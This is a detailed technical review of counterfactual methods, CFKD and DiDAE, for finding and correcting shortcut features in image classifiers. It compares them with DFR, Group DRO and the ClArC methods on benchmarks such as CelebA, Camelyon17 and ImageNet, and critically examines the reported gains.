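A noise code can also preserve too much. With the decoder for ImageNet photographs, the code for a fully inverted image nearly determined the result, so the decoder largely ignored the edit. The researchers could use a weaker inversion, at the price of a less faithful copy of the original. They could also exaggerate the influence of the embedding. The decoder then makes one prediction without the embedding (u₀) and one with it (u_z), and combines them as

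u = u₀ + γ(u_z − u₀)

With γ = 2, the setting used for NICO++ and ImageNet, the embedding has twice its normal influence. Every edit is a compromise between keeping the original image and making the change visible.

### One judgement per direction

DiDAE records the direction that produced each counterfactual, which can save a teacher a lot of work. A *pre-clustered teacher* looks at a collage of before-and-after pairs for one direction and gives a single verdict of true, false or unrealistic. That verdict applies to every counterfactual made with that direction.

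Judging every image takes Q × M × J decisions, where Q is the number of directions, M is the number of classifiers, and J is the number of counterfactuals for each direction and classifier. With two directions, five classifiers and 500 counterfactuals for each pairing, that is 5,000 decisions, while a pre-clustered teacher makes two.

The saving assumes that a direction changes the same feature in every image, which a teacher has to check. The direction that Sobieski and Biecek found for a person's age changed the skin and mouth of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men, probably because older men more often have moustaches. Their direction came from a classifier, but directions from a dictionary built without labels can have the same problem. One wrong verdict also affects hundreds of training images. In the October paper, using the pre-clustered teacher did not reduce the Gain on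 Square but reduced it by about a third on CelebA-Blond, where the directions are less cleanly separated.

The M classifiers must also share a task, because a direction that changes a person's sex gives true counterfactuals for a classifier of sex but false ones for a classifier of hair colour. A teacher who wrote down what each direction changes could reuse those notes for other tasks, but would still have to give new verdicts for each one.

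With a Procrustes dictionary, a program can replace the teacher because each direction is already named after an annotated concept. This requires labels for the confounder, so it doesn't help a developer who doesn't know what the confounder is.

### Ranking directions to find an unknown shortcut

The 6,144 directions in the dictionary are too many to inspect one by one. A common approach is to look at the images in which each direction is most active, but this shows what a dataset contains, not what a classifier uses. For two classes of railway car, for example, this method finds a direction that represents trains in general.

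DiDAE can instead rank the directions by their effect on a particular classifier. It begins with a linear copy of the classifier that uses as few directions as possible. For N images, let y_i be the difference between the classifier's two class scores for image i, and let a_i list how far the image's embedding extends along each direction. The procedure then minimises

(1/N) Σ (β · a_i + b − y_i)² + λ‖β‖₁

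The last term penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most of the weights β to exactly zero. The directions whose weights remain are the candidates. DiDAE tests each one on every image:

1. It calculates whether moving the coefficient to the limit of its range would flip the linear copy's answer. This is a flip in embedding space.
2. If so, it decodes the edited embedding and gives the new image to the real classifier.
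3. If the real answer changes too, it encodes the new image and checks that the coefficient moved in the intended direction. Only then does the flip count as verified.

The number of verified flips determines the ranking.

Bender and colleagues tested this on a linear probe that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats in ImageNet photographs. The probe uses embeddings from DINOv3, a foundation model from Meta, while the dictionary and decoder use CLIP embeddings. Fireboats often spray jets of water, a known shortcut for this class, but a probe trained on the ordinary images was already at least 99.6% accurate. The researchers therefore strengthened the shortcut by keeping only the training images of fireboats in which the dictionary's water-jet direction was active and those of lifeboats in which it was not.

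The water jet ranked first, with 444 flips in embedding space. Of these, 109 also changed the real probe's answer, and 92 passed the final check. A direction automatically labeled "hertfordshire" had the second-most flips in embedding space, 309, but only 4 were verified. Ranking by the linear copy alone would have greatly overstated the importance of the "hertfordshire" direction.

This test was easier than finding a natural shortcut, because the researchers used the same dictionary direction to select the training images. This made it certain that the shortcut corresponded to a single direction, whereas a natural shortcut may be spread over several or be missing from the dictionary. Sparse Numbers has a similar advantage. The number that defines the class and the confounding number were the top two of about 1,000 directions, and no other direction had any verified flips.

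The most interesting result comes from an unmanipulated probe, which the researchers trained on ordinary ImageNet images to tell freight cars from passenger cars using DINOv3 embeddings. The direction with the most verified flips, labelled "bin", changes the body of the car, which is a real feature of the class. Rail tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, followed by graffiti. Neuhaus and colleagues had independently reported graffiti as a spurious feature of freight cars in 2023. Bender and colleagues describe the rail-track shortcut as new.

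The evidence for the tracks shortcut is weaker than the ranking suggests. The edits often produce a view down an empty track rather than adding rails beside or beneath a passenger car, and the probe classifies this view as a freight car. An empty track belongs to neither class, so this classification doesn't show that tracks would mislead the probe when a passenger car is in view. Among the test images with tracks, the probe misclassified only 1 of 17 passenger cars and 1 of 28 freight cars. A clearer test would insert tracks into photographs of passenger cars without altering the cars.

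The final check only establishes that the intended coefficient moved in the right direction. If an edit adds tracks and also removes the car, the flip still counts as verified. Verification therefore filters out failed edits, but it doesn't prove that the named feature changed the answer.

### Speed and image quality compared with SCE

Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE with SCE, the strongest of the gradient-based explainers, on three datasets. All rows except the first are percentages. "Flip rate" is the earlier NAFR, and "confirmed flips" is the earlier NA.

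| Measure | Square: SCE | Square: DiDAE | CelebA-Blond: SCE | CelebA-Blond: DiDAE | Camelyon17: SCE | Camelyon17: DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals per second | 0.02 | 47.8 | 0.02 | 14.3 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Flip rate | 92.1 | 81.9 | 96.5 | 58.9 | 43.0 | 58.3 |
| Confirmed flips | 93.4 | 84.3 | 96.5 | 82.7 | 78.9 | 61.7 |
| Diversity | 73.3 | 66.1 | 22.8 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Sparsity | 84.0 | 75.5 | 29.5 | 61.1 | 16.3 | 31.5 |
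| Unbiasedness | 81.5 | 96.5 | 77.9 | 72.3 | 76.4 | 56.8 |

SCE takes about 14 hours to make 1,000 counterfactuals. DiDAE takes 21 seconds on Square, 70 seconds on CelebA-Blond and 48 minutes on Camelyon17. This makes DiDAE about 2,400 times faster on Square but only about 17 times faster on Camelyon17, where its decoder is larger and takes 50 steps instead of 20. FastDiME was slightly faster than DiDAE on Camelyon17, at 0.43 counterfactuals per second. According to the January paper, DiDAE was up to 3,200 times faster than SCE. That figure and the later figure of 2,400 are both rough, because they divide by SCE's speed rounded to 0.02 per second.

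SCE produces better counterfactuals than DiDAE on Square by most measures. SCE can lock one region while changing another, which suits Square because the square and the background occupy different pixels. DiDAE cannot confine an edit to a region because it changes the embedding of the whole image. Its only clear advantage in quality on Square is unbiasedness, meaning that its edits change the background about as often as the student relies on it. The difference in diversity is not meaningful, since both methods' scores varied by around 40 points between runs.

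On CelebA-Blond, SCE flips the student's answer far more often, but DiDAE's edits are more varied and more often change only one feature. DiDAE's scores for diversity, sparsity and unbiasedness are probably somewhat too high, because the oracle that measures how blond and how male a face looks was trained on the same annotations as DiDAE's dictionary. The researchers acknowledge this overlap, which makes the oracle's two axes match the directions of the edits.

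In the random sample of 16 photographs where SCE often added mask-like textures, DiDAE almost always changed hair colour or sex as intended, and the results looked natural. But many of these edits did not flip the student's answer, because this student relied about equally on both features. DiDAE's developers judged the images by eye, knowing which method had produced each one. They propose a blinded study with human judges.

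DiDAE's results are least convincing on Camelyon17. It flips more answers than SCE, but SCE does better on confirmed flips and unbiasedness, though SCE's figures come from a single run. DiDAE's diversity of 7.9% means that its two counterfactuals of a tissue image usually changed tumour appearance and staining in nearly the same proportions. DiDAE edited the two of the dictionary's 1,024 directions that had the largest weights in the student's linear copy. Those two directions apparently don't separate the tumour from the stain, although the dictionary is meant to do so.

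### Where the edits break down

DiDAE is limited by the quality of its dictionary. If a direction doesn't match anything a person would recognise, its counterfactuals will be reproducible but hard to judge. Automatic names don't solve this problem, because they can be misleading. In the freight-car experiment, the directions named "bin" and "travelling" both changed the body of the car, which neither word suggests. A teacher who relied on the names alone could easily have marked both directions as spurious.

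The decoder matters as much. For Camelyon17, Bender and colleagues found that a decoder trained from scratch on 1,000 tissue images was not realistic enough, so they adapted PathLDM, a generator already trained on such images. DiDAE may therefore be unusable in fields with few images and no such generator. Preechakul and colleagues report that diffusion autoencoders still reconstruct images well when those images are unlike their training data, because the noise code holds so much detail, but that the codes for such images may no longer be suitable for editing. Checking that the decoder reproduces an unedited image is therefore not enough to show that it can be used for editing.

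Counterfactuals are harder to make for ordinary photographs than for faces or squares. On ImageNet, far fewer of the flips in embedding space remained after decoding, and many of those that did changed the whole scene, as with the empty railway tracks. Bender and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that this is because the photographs are so varied. Faces are similar enough that a small step in the embedding can lead from one realistic face to another, but a step between two kinds of railway scene may pass through embeddings that match no real image, so the decoder produces a different picture.

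## How much do these methods improve accuracy on unbalanced data?

Counterfactual correction has raised average group accuracy (AGA) by between 0 and 43 points. The largest improvement was on the synthetic Square images. The smallest improvements were on tissue images with an asymmetric correlation and for an ImageNet classifier that was already nearly perfect.

### The 2025 comparison

Bender and colleagues (2025) tested CFKD against five alternatives on five datasets, with SCE as the explainer and an oracle as the teacher. On four datasets, every method had 1,000 images in which the confounder agreed with the label 98% of the time (a correlation of 0.96). The fifth dataset, of follicle images, kept its natural correlation. Group DRO, DFR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC received the true group labels. The table shows AGA on test data, in per cent.

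| Dataset | Original | DiffAug | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| CelebA-Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| CelebA-Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

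CFKD came first on four datasets, but RR-ClArC beat it on Camelyon17 by 81.3% to 78.7%. CFKD's Gain, the share of the gap to a perfect AGA that it closed, was 89% on Square, 58% on CelebA-Smiling, 53% on the follicle dataset, 52% on Camelyon17 and 23% on CelebA-Blond.

The method's lead over the best alternative was largest on datasets where the researchers had created the confounder themselves. It led by 16 points on Square and by 11 on CelebA-Smiling, where the confounder is a watermark. With natural confounders, it led by 4 points on the follicles and 1.6 on CelebA-Blond, and trailed by 2.6 on Camelyon17. An explainer can probably change a background's brightness or a watermark more cleanly than a person's apparent sex or the staining of a tissue sample.

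Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The smallest group in the CelebA-Blond test set has 165 images, so the choice of test images alone gives a classifier's AGA a standard error of about one point. Training adds more variation, which the 2025 paper doesn't measure because it has no repeated runs.

DiffAug shows how much a student gains from generated variations of its training images when no teacher judges them. On CelebA-Smiling, it gained 11.8 points, about 40% of CFKD's improvement, so some of CFKD's gain there may come from the extra variety in the images. On Square, DiffAug gained only 3.8 points, compared with 43.4 for CFKD.

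### More images and weaker correlations

Bender and colleagues (2025) also varied the number of images and the strength of the correlation on Square and CelebA-Smiling. CFKD already worked well with 1,000 images and kept improving with more. DFR and RR-ClArC failed with few images. They improved faster than CFKD as the dataset grew, but didn't catch up within the range tested. At 98% agreement, each minority group has about 10 images in a dataset of 1,000 and about 100 in a dataset of 10,000, so methods that rely on these images have much more data in the larger dataset.

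Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was almost 89% on the full CelebA data, where the smallest training group has well over 1,000 images. With eight training images in each minority group, no method in Delzer and Bender's comparison got above 56%. The networks and test sets differ, so the gap isn't entirely due to the number of images. Still, a developer who can find and label a thousand minority images probably has little need for counterfactuals.

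As the correlation grew stronger, CFKD's accuracy barely changed on Square and fell moderately on CelebA-Smiling, while the accuracy of DFR and RR-ClArC dropped sharply. CFKD helped even when there was no correlation. Bender and colleagues conclude that it must have passed on knowledge about other, unknown confounders. A simpler possible explanation is that the oracle had learned from an extended dataset and CFKD transferred some of the benefit of that extra data, as ordinary distillation would. RR-ClArC achieved a similar improvement without a correlation, but only after an extensive search for good settings.

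### When one class is rare

In most of these experiments, the two classes are equally common and only some groups are rare. *Imbalanced classification through the lens of spurious correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) connects shortcuts with the other common kind of imbalance, in which one class is much rarer.

A small class makes accidental shortcuts more likely. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features that have nothing to do with the class, each present in half of all images. The chance that a given feature is present in at least 18 of 20 images is about 0.02%, so about two of these features would look like good evidence for a class with 20 images. With 200 images in the class, any of them would be extremely unlikely to reach 90% by chance.

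CFKD could break such accidental links, but it wouldn't necessarily make the rare class less rare, because a false counterfactual keeps its original label. If every image in a set of 950 common-class and 50 rare-class images yields one false counterfactual, the rare class still makes up 5% of the data.

### A probe on a pathology model

The 2025 paper includes one test of a large pretrained encoder on data with a natural confounder. Bender and colleagues repeated the Camelyon17 experiment with UNI, the encoder for tissue images. They tested it both frozen, with a linear probe on top, and fine-tuned on the 1,000 images. The table shows AGA and CFKD's Gain, in per cent.

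| Classifier | Original | DFR | CFKD | CFKD's Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained from scratch | 55.3 | 71.9 | 78.7 | 52 |
| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9 | 68.3 | 70.6 | 8 |
| UNI, frozen | 70.6 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 16 |

Before correction, the frozen encoder's AGA was 15 points higher than the ResNet-18's. Fine-tuning the encoder lowered its AGA by almost three points, perhaps because training on confounded images made its features reflect staining more strongly.

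After correction, the small ResNet-18 did better than either version of UNI. This may be because the explainer, SCE, produced poor counterfactuals for UNI. Bender and Morik later called SCE incompatible with probes. DiDAE should suit a frozen encoder better, but the October 2026 paper tests it on Camelyon17 only with a ResNet-18.

CFKD beat DFR by 1.6 points on the frozen encoder. DFR had the true group labels and CFKD had an oracle, so this result mainly shows that both methods can improve a probe on a real foundation model, though the gains are much smaller than the headline gains for networks trained from scratch.

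### The reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender set out to compare the correction methods under equal conditions. They reported worst-group accuracy as well as AGA and added the asymmetric datasets, in which only one class has a rare group.

Their study does not independently replicate the 2025 paper. The two papers share authors and uncorrected classifiers, and of the 25 AGA scores that both report for the same correction method and dataset, 20 are identical to the decimal. These include all five CFKD scores, which almost certainly come from the same runs.

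Four of the five scores that differ are for DFR. On the follicles, DFR rose from 73.3% to 82.7%, and on Camelyon17 it fell from 71.9% to 63.2%. Changes this large in a simple method show how much the results depend on implementation details. The new DFR score reduces CFKD's lead on the follicles to 1.2 points. The smallest follicle group has only 24 images outside the training set, so even if all 24 were test images, one changed answer would move AGA by about one point.

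The asymmetric results are new. The table shows AGA, with worst-group accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

| Dataset | Original | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 68.1 (12.0) | 73.9 (50.0) | 77.1 (58.8) | 85.2 (63.0) | 92.4 (81.0) | 91.5 (78.0) |
| CelebA-Smiling | 59.4 (1.0) | 58.2 (1.5) | 64.0 (42.7) | 65.6 (14.3) | 80.5 (65.4) | 86.6 (84.4) |
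| CelebA-Blond | 76.2 (40.6) | 76.9 (41.8) | 77.2 (43.0) | 77.1 (55.8) | 78.6 (66.1) | 87.2 (67.9) |
| Camelyon17 | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |

CFKD did very well on the CelebA tasks, and on CelebA-Blond it was the only method to improve AGA by more than three points. On Camelyon17, DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC each raised AGA by about six points, while CFKD and RR-ClArC did not help. Group DRO and DFR had almost the same AGA on Camelyon17, but Group DRO was much more accurate on its worst group.

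Delzer and Bender tested the methods in nine settings: symmetric and asymmetric versions of four datasets, plus the follicles. CFKD had the highest AGA in six of them. It had the highest worst-group accuracy in only four, compared with three for RR-ClArC and one each for DFR and Group DRO. Averaged over the nine settings, CFKD led RR-ClArC by 84.1% to 78.9% in AGA but only by 63.4% to 60.5% in worst-group accuracy.

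The difference between average group accuracy (AGA) and worst-group accuracy matters most on the symmetric version of Camelyon17. CFKD had an AGA of 78.7%, but its accuracy was only 45.9% on the worst group and averaged about 90% on the other three. RR-ClArC reached 68.7% on its worst group, P-ClArC 62.6% and Group DRO 53.9%. A hospital would have good reason to prefer any of these three methods to CFKD, which misclassified more than half of one group. CFKD's worst-group accuracy was also close to 50% on the symmetric versions of CelebA-Smiling and CelebA-Blond, so correction weakened the shortcut but did not remove it.

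Delzer and Bender write that, to their knowledge, the independent benchmarks in this field don't yet include CFKD or RR-ClArC. Other correction methods have often had mixed results on those benchmarks, and ordinary training has sometimes matched or beaten the leading ones. These results are a reason for caution about any method that only its developers have tested. The code is public, so other groups could run the comparison.

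### When the group labels are inferred

Delzer and Bender then replaced the true group labels with labels from SpRAy. They could do this in only five of the nine settings, because SpRAy's labels were too poor in the others. The table shows the average AGA (in per cent) over those five settings.

| Method | True labels | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | 71.0 | 70.2 |
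| P-ClArC | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| CFKD (no group labels) | 85.0 | 85.0 |

The original classifiers averaged 63.7%, so DFR lost about two thirds of its benefit and Group DRO lost very little. The averages also hide large changes on individual datasets, such as RR-ClArC's fall of almost 12 points on CelebA-Smiling.

Delzer and Bender take the results as further evidence that CFKD has an advantage because it needs no group labels. That is reasonable when the teacher is a human. In this experiment, however, CFKD's teacher was an oracle trained on data balanced using the true group labels, which the other methods no longer had. A fairer test would train the oracle on data balanced with SpRAy's labels, or have people judge the counterfactuals.

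### DiDAE compared with gradient search

Bender and colleagues (2026) tested DiDAE as CFKD's explainer. They allowed every explainer 800 training and 200 validation counterfactuals and one round of retraining. As before, the teacher was an oracle and the student was a ResNet-18. The table shows Gain in per cent. Figures with ± are the mean and standard deviation of four complete runs, and the others come from a single run.

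| Explainer | Square | CelebA-Blond | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 77.0 ± 2.2 | 35.5 ± 2.3 | 35.0 ± 10.0 |
| FastDiME | 66.3 ± 7.4 | 13.1 ± 3.2 | 15.3 ± 3.1 |
| DiME | 69.1 ± 3.5 | 16.0 | −3.9 |
| Diffusion autoencoder | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 5.0 ± 13.8 | 12.5 ± 22.2 |

SCE is clearly better on Square. On CelebA-Blond, DiDAE's average Gain over four runs is 35.5% (95% confidence interval roughly 31% to 40%), compared with a single result of 23.4% for SCE. DiDAE's advantage is probably real, but it amounts to only about three points of AGA. From an original AGA of 72.7%, DiDAE reaches about 82.4% and SCE about 79.1%.

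The Camelyon17 result is much less certain, because the same calculation gives an interval from about 17% to 53%, which includes SCE's 22.2%. The training data contained no minority images, so any improvement is notable. But if the original classifier's accuracy was close to chance, a Gain of 35% means an AGA of only about 67%.

DiDAE may not be the best explainer on Camelyon17 either. Zeid and Bender's SCE-LITE-HQ had a higher Gain there (47.9%). The setting was probably the same, since both papers report 22.2% for SCE. The October comparison does not include SCE-LITE-HQ.

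SCE's only result on CelebA-Blond also appears in three papers, which seem to rely on one run. The 2025 scores of 72.7% and 79.1% convert to a Gain of 23.4%, the same figure given in the January and October 2026 papers.

Every explainer had the same budget, so DiDAE's speed did not contribute to its Gain. A developer could use that speed to make many more counterfactuals or run more rounds of correction. It is unclear whether this would help, because Delzer and Bender found that further rounds of CFKD bring diminishing returns.

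### The January claim

In January 2026, Bender and Morik described an earlier version of DiDAE as the state of the art in correcting shortcuts. In their table, it had an AGA of 91.9% on Square and 78.3% on CelebA-Blond, ahead of the four methods that use group labels. They left out CFKD with SCE, which had scored 94.5% and 79.1% in the 2025 paper. Elsewhere in their 2026 paper, they acknowledged that SCE gave slightly better results.

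The table's baseline is also inconsistent with its other scores. The table lists the original CelebA-Blond classifier at 74.3%, but its scores for the competing methods match those in the 2025 paper, where the original classifier scored 72.7%. Group DRO's 73.0% therefore looks like a decline from 74.3%, although it was a slight improvement on 72.7%.

After the researchers revised DiDAE, its Gain rose from 20.4% to 35.5% on CelebA-Blond but fell from 82.6% to 77.0% on Square. They tested both versions on the same two datasets, so the later design may suit them particularly well, and a new dataset would be a stricter test.

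### Counterfactuals or projection for a frozen probe?

A developer using a linear probe could skip image generation and remove the confounder's direction from the embedding instead. Bender and colleagues (2026) compared this projection with CFKD on the same probes and also varied other parts of the method. Each figure is the Gain from a single run, in per cent.

| Student | Correction | Square | CelebA-Blond |
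|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CFKD, oracle teacher | 79.2 | 32.7 |
| ResNet-18 | CFKD, one judgement per direction | 80.1 | 20.9 |
| ResNet-18 | CFKD, SVD dictionary | 78.2 | not tested |
| Probe | CFKD, oracle teacher | 84.7 | 70.6 |
| Probe | Projection | 53.4 | 22.6 |

CFKD did far better than projection on both datasets. Bender and colleagues explain that a foundation model stores a concept in several directions, so removing one leaves the others. The earlier example of an encoder that represents the confounder k twice shows how CFKD avoids this problem:

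z = (c, 3k, 2k)

Removing the second coordinate by projection still leaves 2k for the probe to use. If a counterfactual image changes the confounder, the encoder maps it to (c, −3k, −2k), because both copies of the confounder depend on what the image shows. Training on this image with its original label makes the probe rely less on both copies, even if the researcher doesn't know how many exist.

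This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. Projection would also do badly if the dictionary's direction for the confounder were slightly wrong. One could separate the two explanations by removing further directions until no probe can recover the confounder from the embedding, which would also make projection a stronger competitor to CFKD. Projection also has the practical advantage of needing neither a generator nor a teacher for individual images.

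The probes' high Gains don't necessarily mean high accuracy, because Gain depends on the starting accuracy. In the January paper, CFKD raised the probe's AGA on CelebA-Blond from 55.0% to 72.3%, which is still slightly below the 72.7% of an uncorrected ResNet-18. The October paper uses a different CLIP encoder and reports only Gains in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the corrected probe or the corrected ResNet-18 is more accurate.

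Probes are also the easiest case for DiDAE, because it edits the same embedding that the probe takes as input. Bender and colleagues therefore regard their ResNet-18 results as the more realistic estimate.

The other rows give results for versions that need fewer judgements or no concept labels. Gain on CelebA-Blond fell from 32.7% to 20.9% with one judgement for each direction of change instead of one for each image. The researchers made these judgements themselves and knew the confounder, so a less informed teacher might do worse. On Square, the result was only one point lower with a dictionary built without concept labels (SVD), but the encoder had been trained to predict the brightness of the background.

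### DiDAE compared with methods that use group labels

Bender and colleagues (2026) report that DiDAE beats all four label-based methods on Square and on NICO++, where the task is to tell crocodiles from lizards and the confounder is the animal's surroundings. They did not include CelebA-Blond in this comparison, so the middle column below is based on the 2025 scores. All figures are Gains in per cent.

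| Method | Square | CelebA-Blond, from 2025 scores | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 20.8 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| DFR | 2.0 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| P-ClArC | 56.2 | 6.2 | −5.0 |
| RR-ClArC | 56.2 | 6.6 | 10.7 |
| DiDAE | 80.1 | 20.9 | 16.3 |

The DiDAE figures for Square and CelebA-Blond use one judgement per direction. With the missing column, the ranking would be the same, but DiDAE's lead over DFR would be only about three points. With an oracle that judges every image, DiDAE's Gain is 35.5%, about twice DFR's.

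The Square figures for the four competing methods match the 2025 scores converted to Gain, apart from rounding. They are therefore the 2025 results, and they share the weaknesses of those experiments, including the tiny validation groups.

On NICO++, correction raised the student's AGA from 57% to 64%. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%, and the corrected classifier is still wrong more than a third of the time. Assuming RR-ClArC started from the same AGA, it reached about 62%.

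Bender and colleagues say the ClArC methods failed on NICO++ because the confounder is the whole background instead of a small artefact. But the confounder on Square is also the whole background, and both methods had a Gain of 56.2% there. The variety of the backgrounds in NICO++ may be a better explanation. The brightness of the background in Square can correspond to a single direction in the network's activations, whereas the rocks and grass in NICO++ probably differ in many ways at once.

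These comparisons omit other methods that work without group labels for training, such as JTT, GEORGE, XRM and the method of Li and colleagues. DiffAug is the only competitor in the 2025 table that uses no group labels, and it isn't designed to remove shortcuts. The group-inference methods might do badly with eight training images in each minority group, but they are the natural alternatives to CFKD for a developer without group labels.

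### Repairs guided by the ranking

In the last set of experiments, a teacher marked the spurious directions in DiDAE's ranking, and CFKD used only the counterfactuals from those directions. The NICO++ result above comes from this procedure. Bender and colleagues (2026) report the following AGA scores, in per cent.

| Task | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Numbers | 74 | 87 | 48.7 |
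| NICO++ | 57 | 64 | 16.3 |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | 95.5 | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Freight car or passenger car | 96.4 | 97.2 | 21.6 |

An oracle was the teacher for the first two tasks. For the two ImageNet tasks, the paper's first author judged the directions from pairs of images, which is closer to how a developer would use the method. However, the first author knew that the researchers had strengthened the water-jet shortcut in the fireboat data.

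As intended, the fireboat repair helped most on images without a water jet, where accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1%. Accuracy on images with a jet rose from 98.8% to 99.3%. But the probe trained on the unfiltered images was at least 99.6% accurate, so training on those images is still better when they are available.

The freight-car probe is the only ImageNet example with a naturally learned shortcut, and it made only two errors on cars with tracks, so there was little to correct. AGA weights the four groups equally, so correcting the one misclassified freight car out of 28 would raise AGA by about 0.9 points, more than the reported improvement of 0.8. The Gain of 21.6% may therefore depend on very few images, and it is weak evidence that the repair made the probe rely less on tracks.
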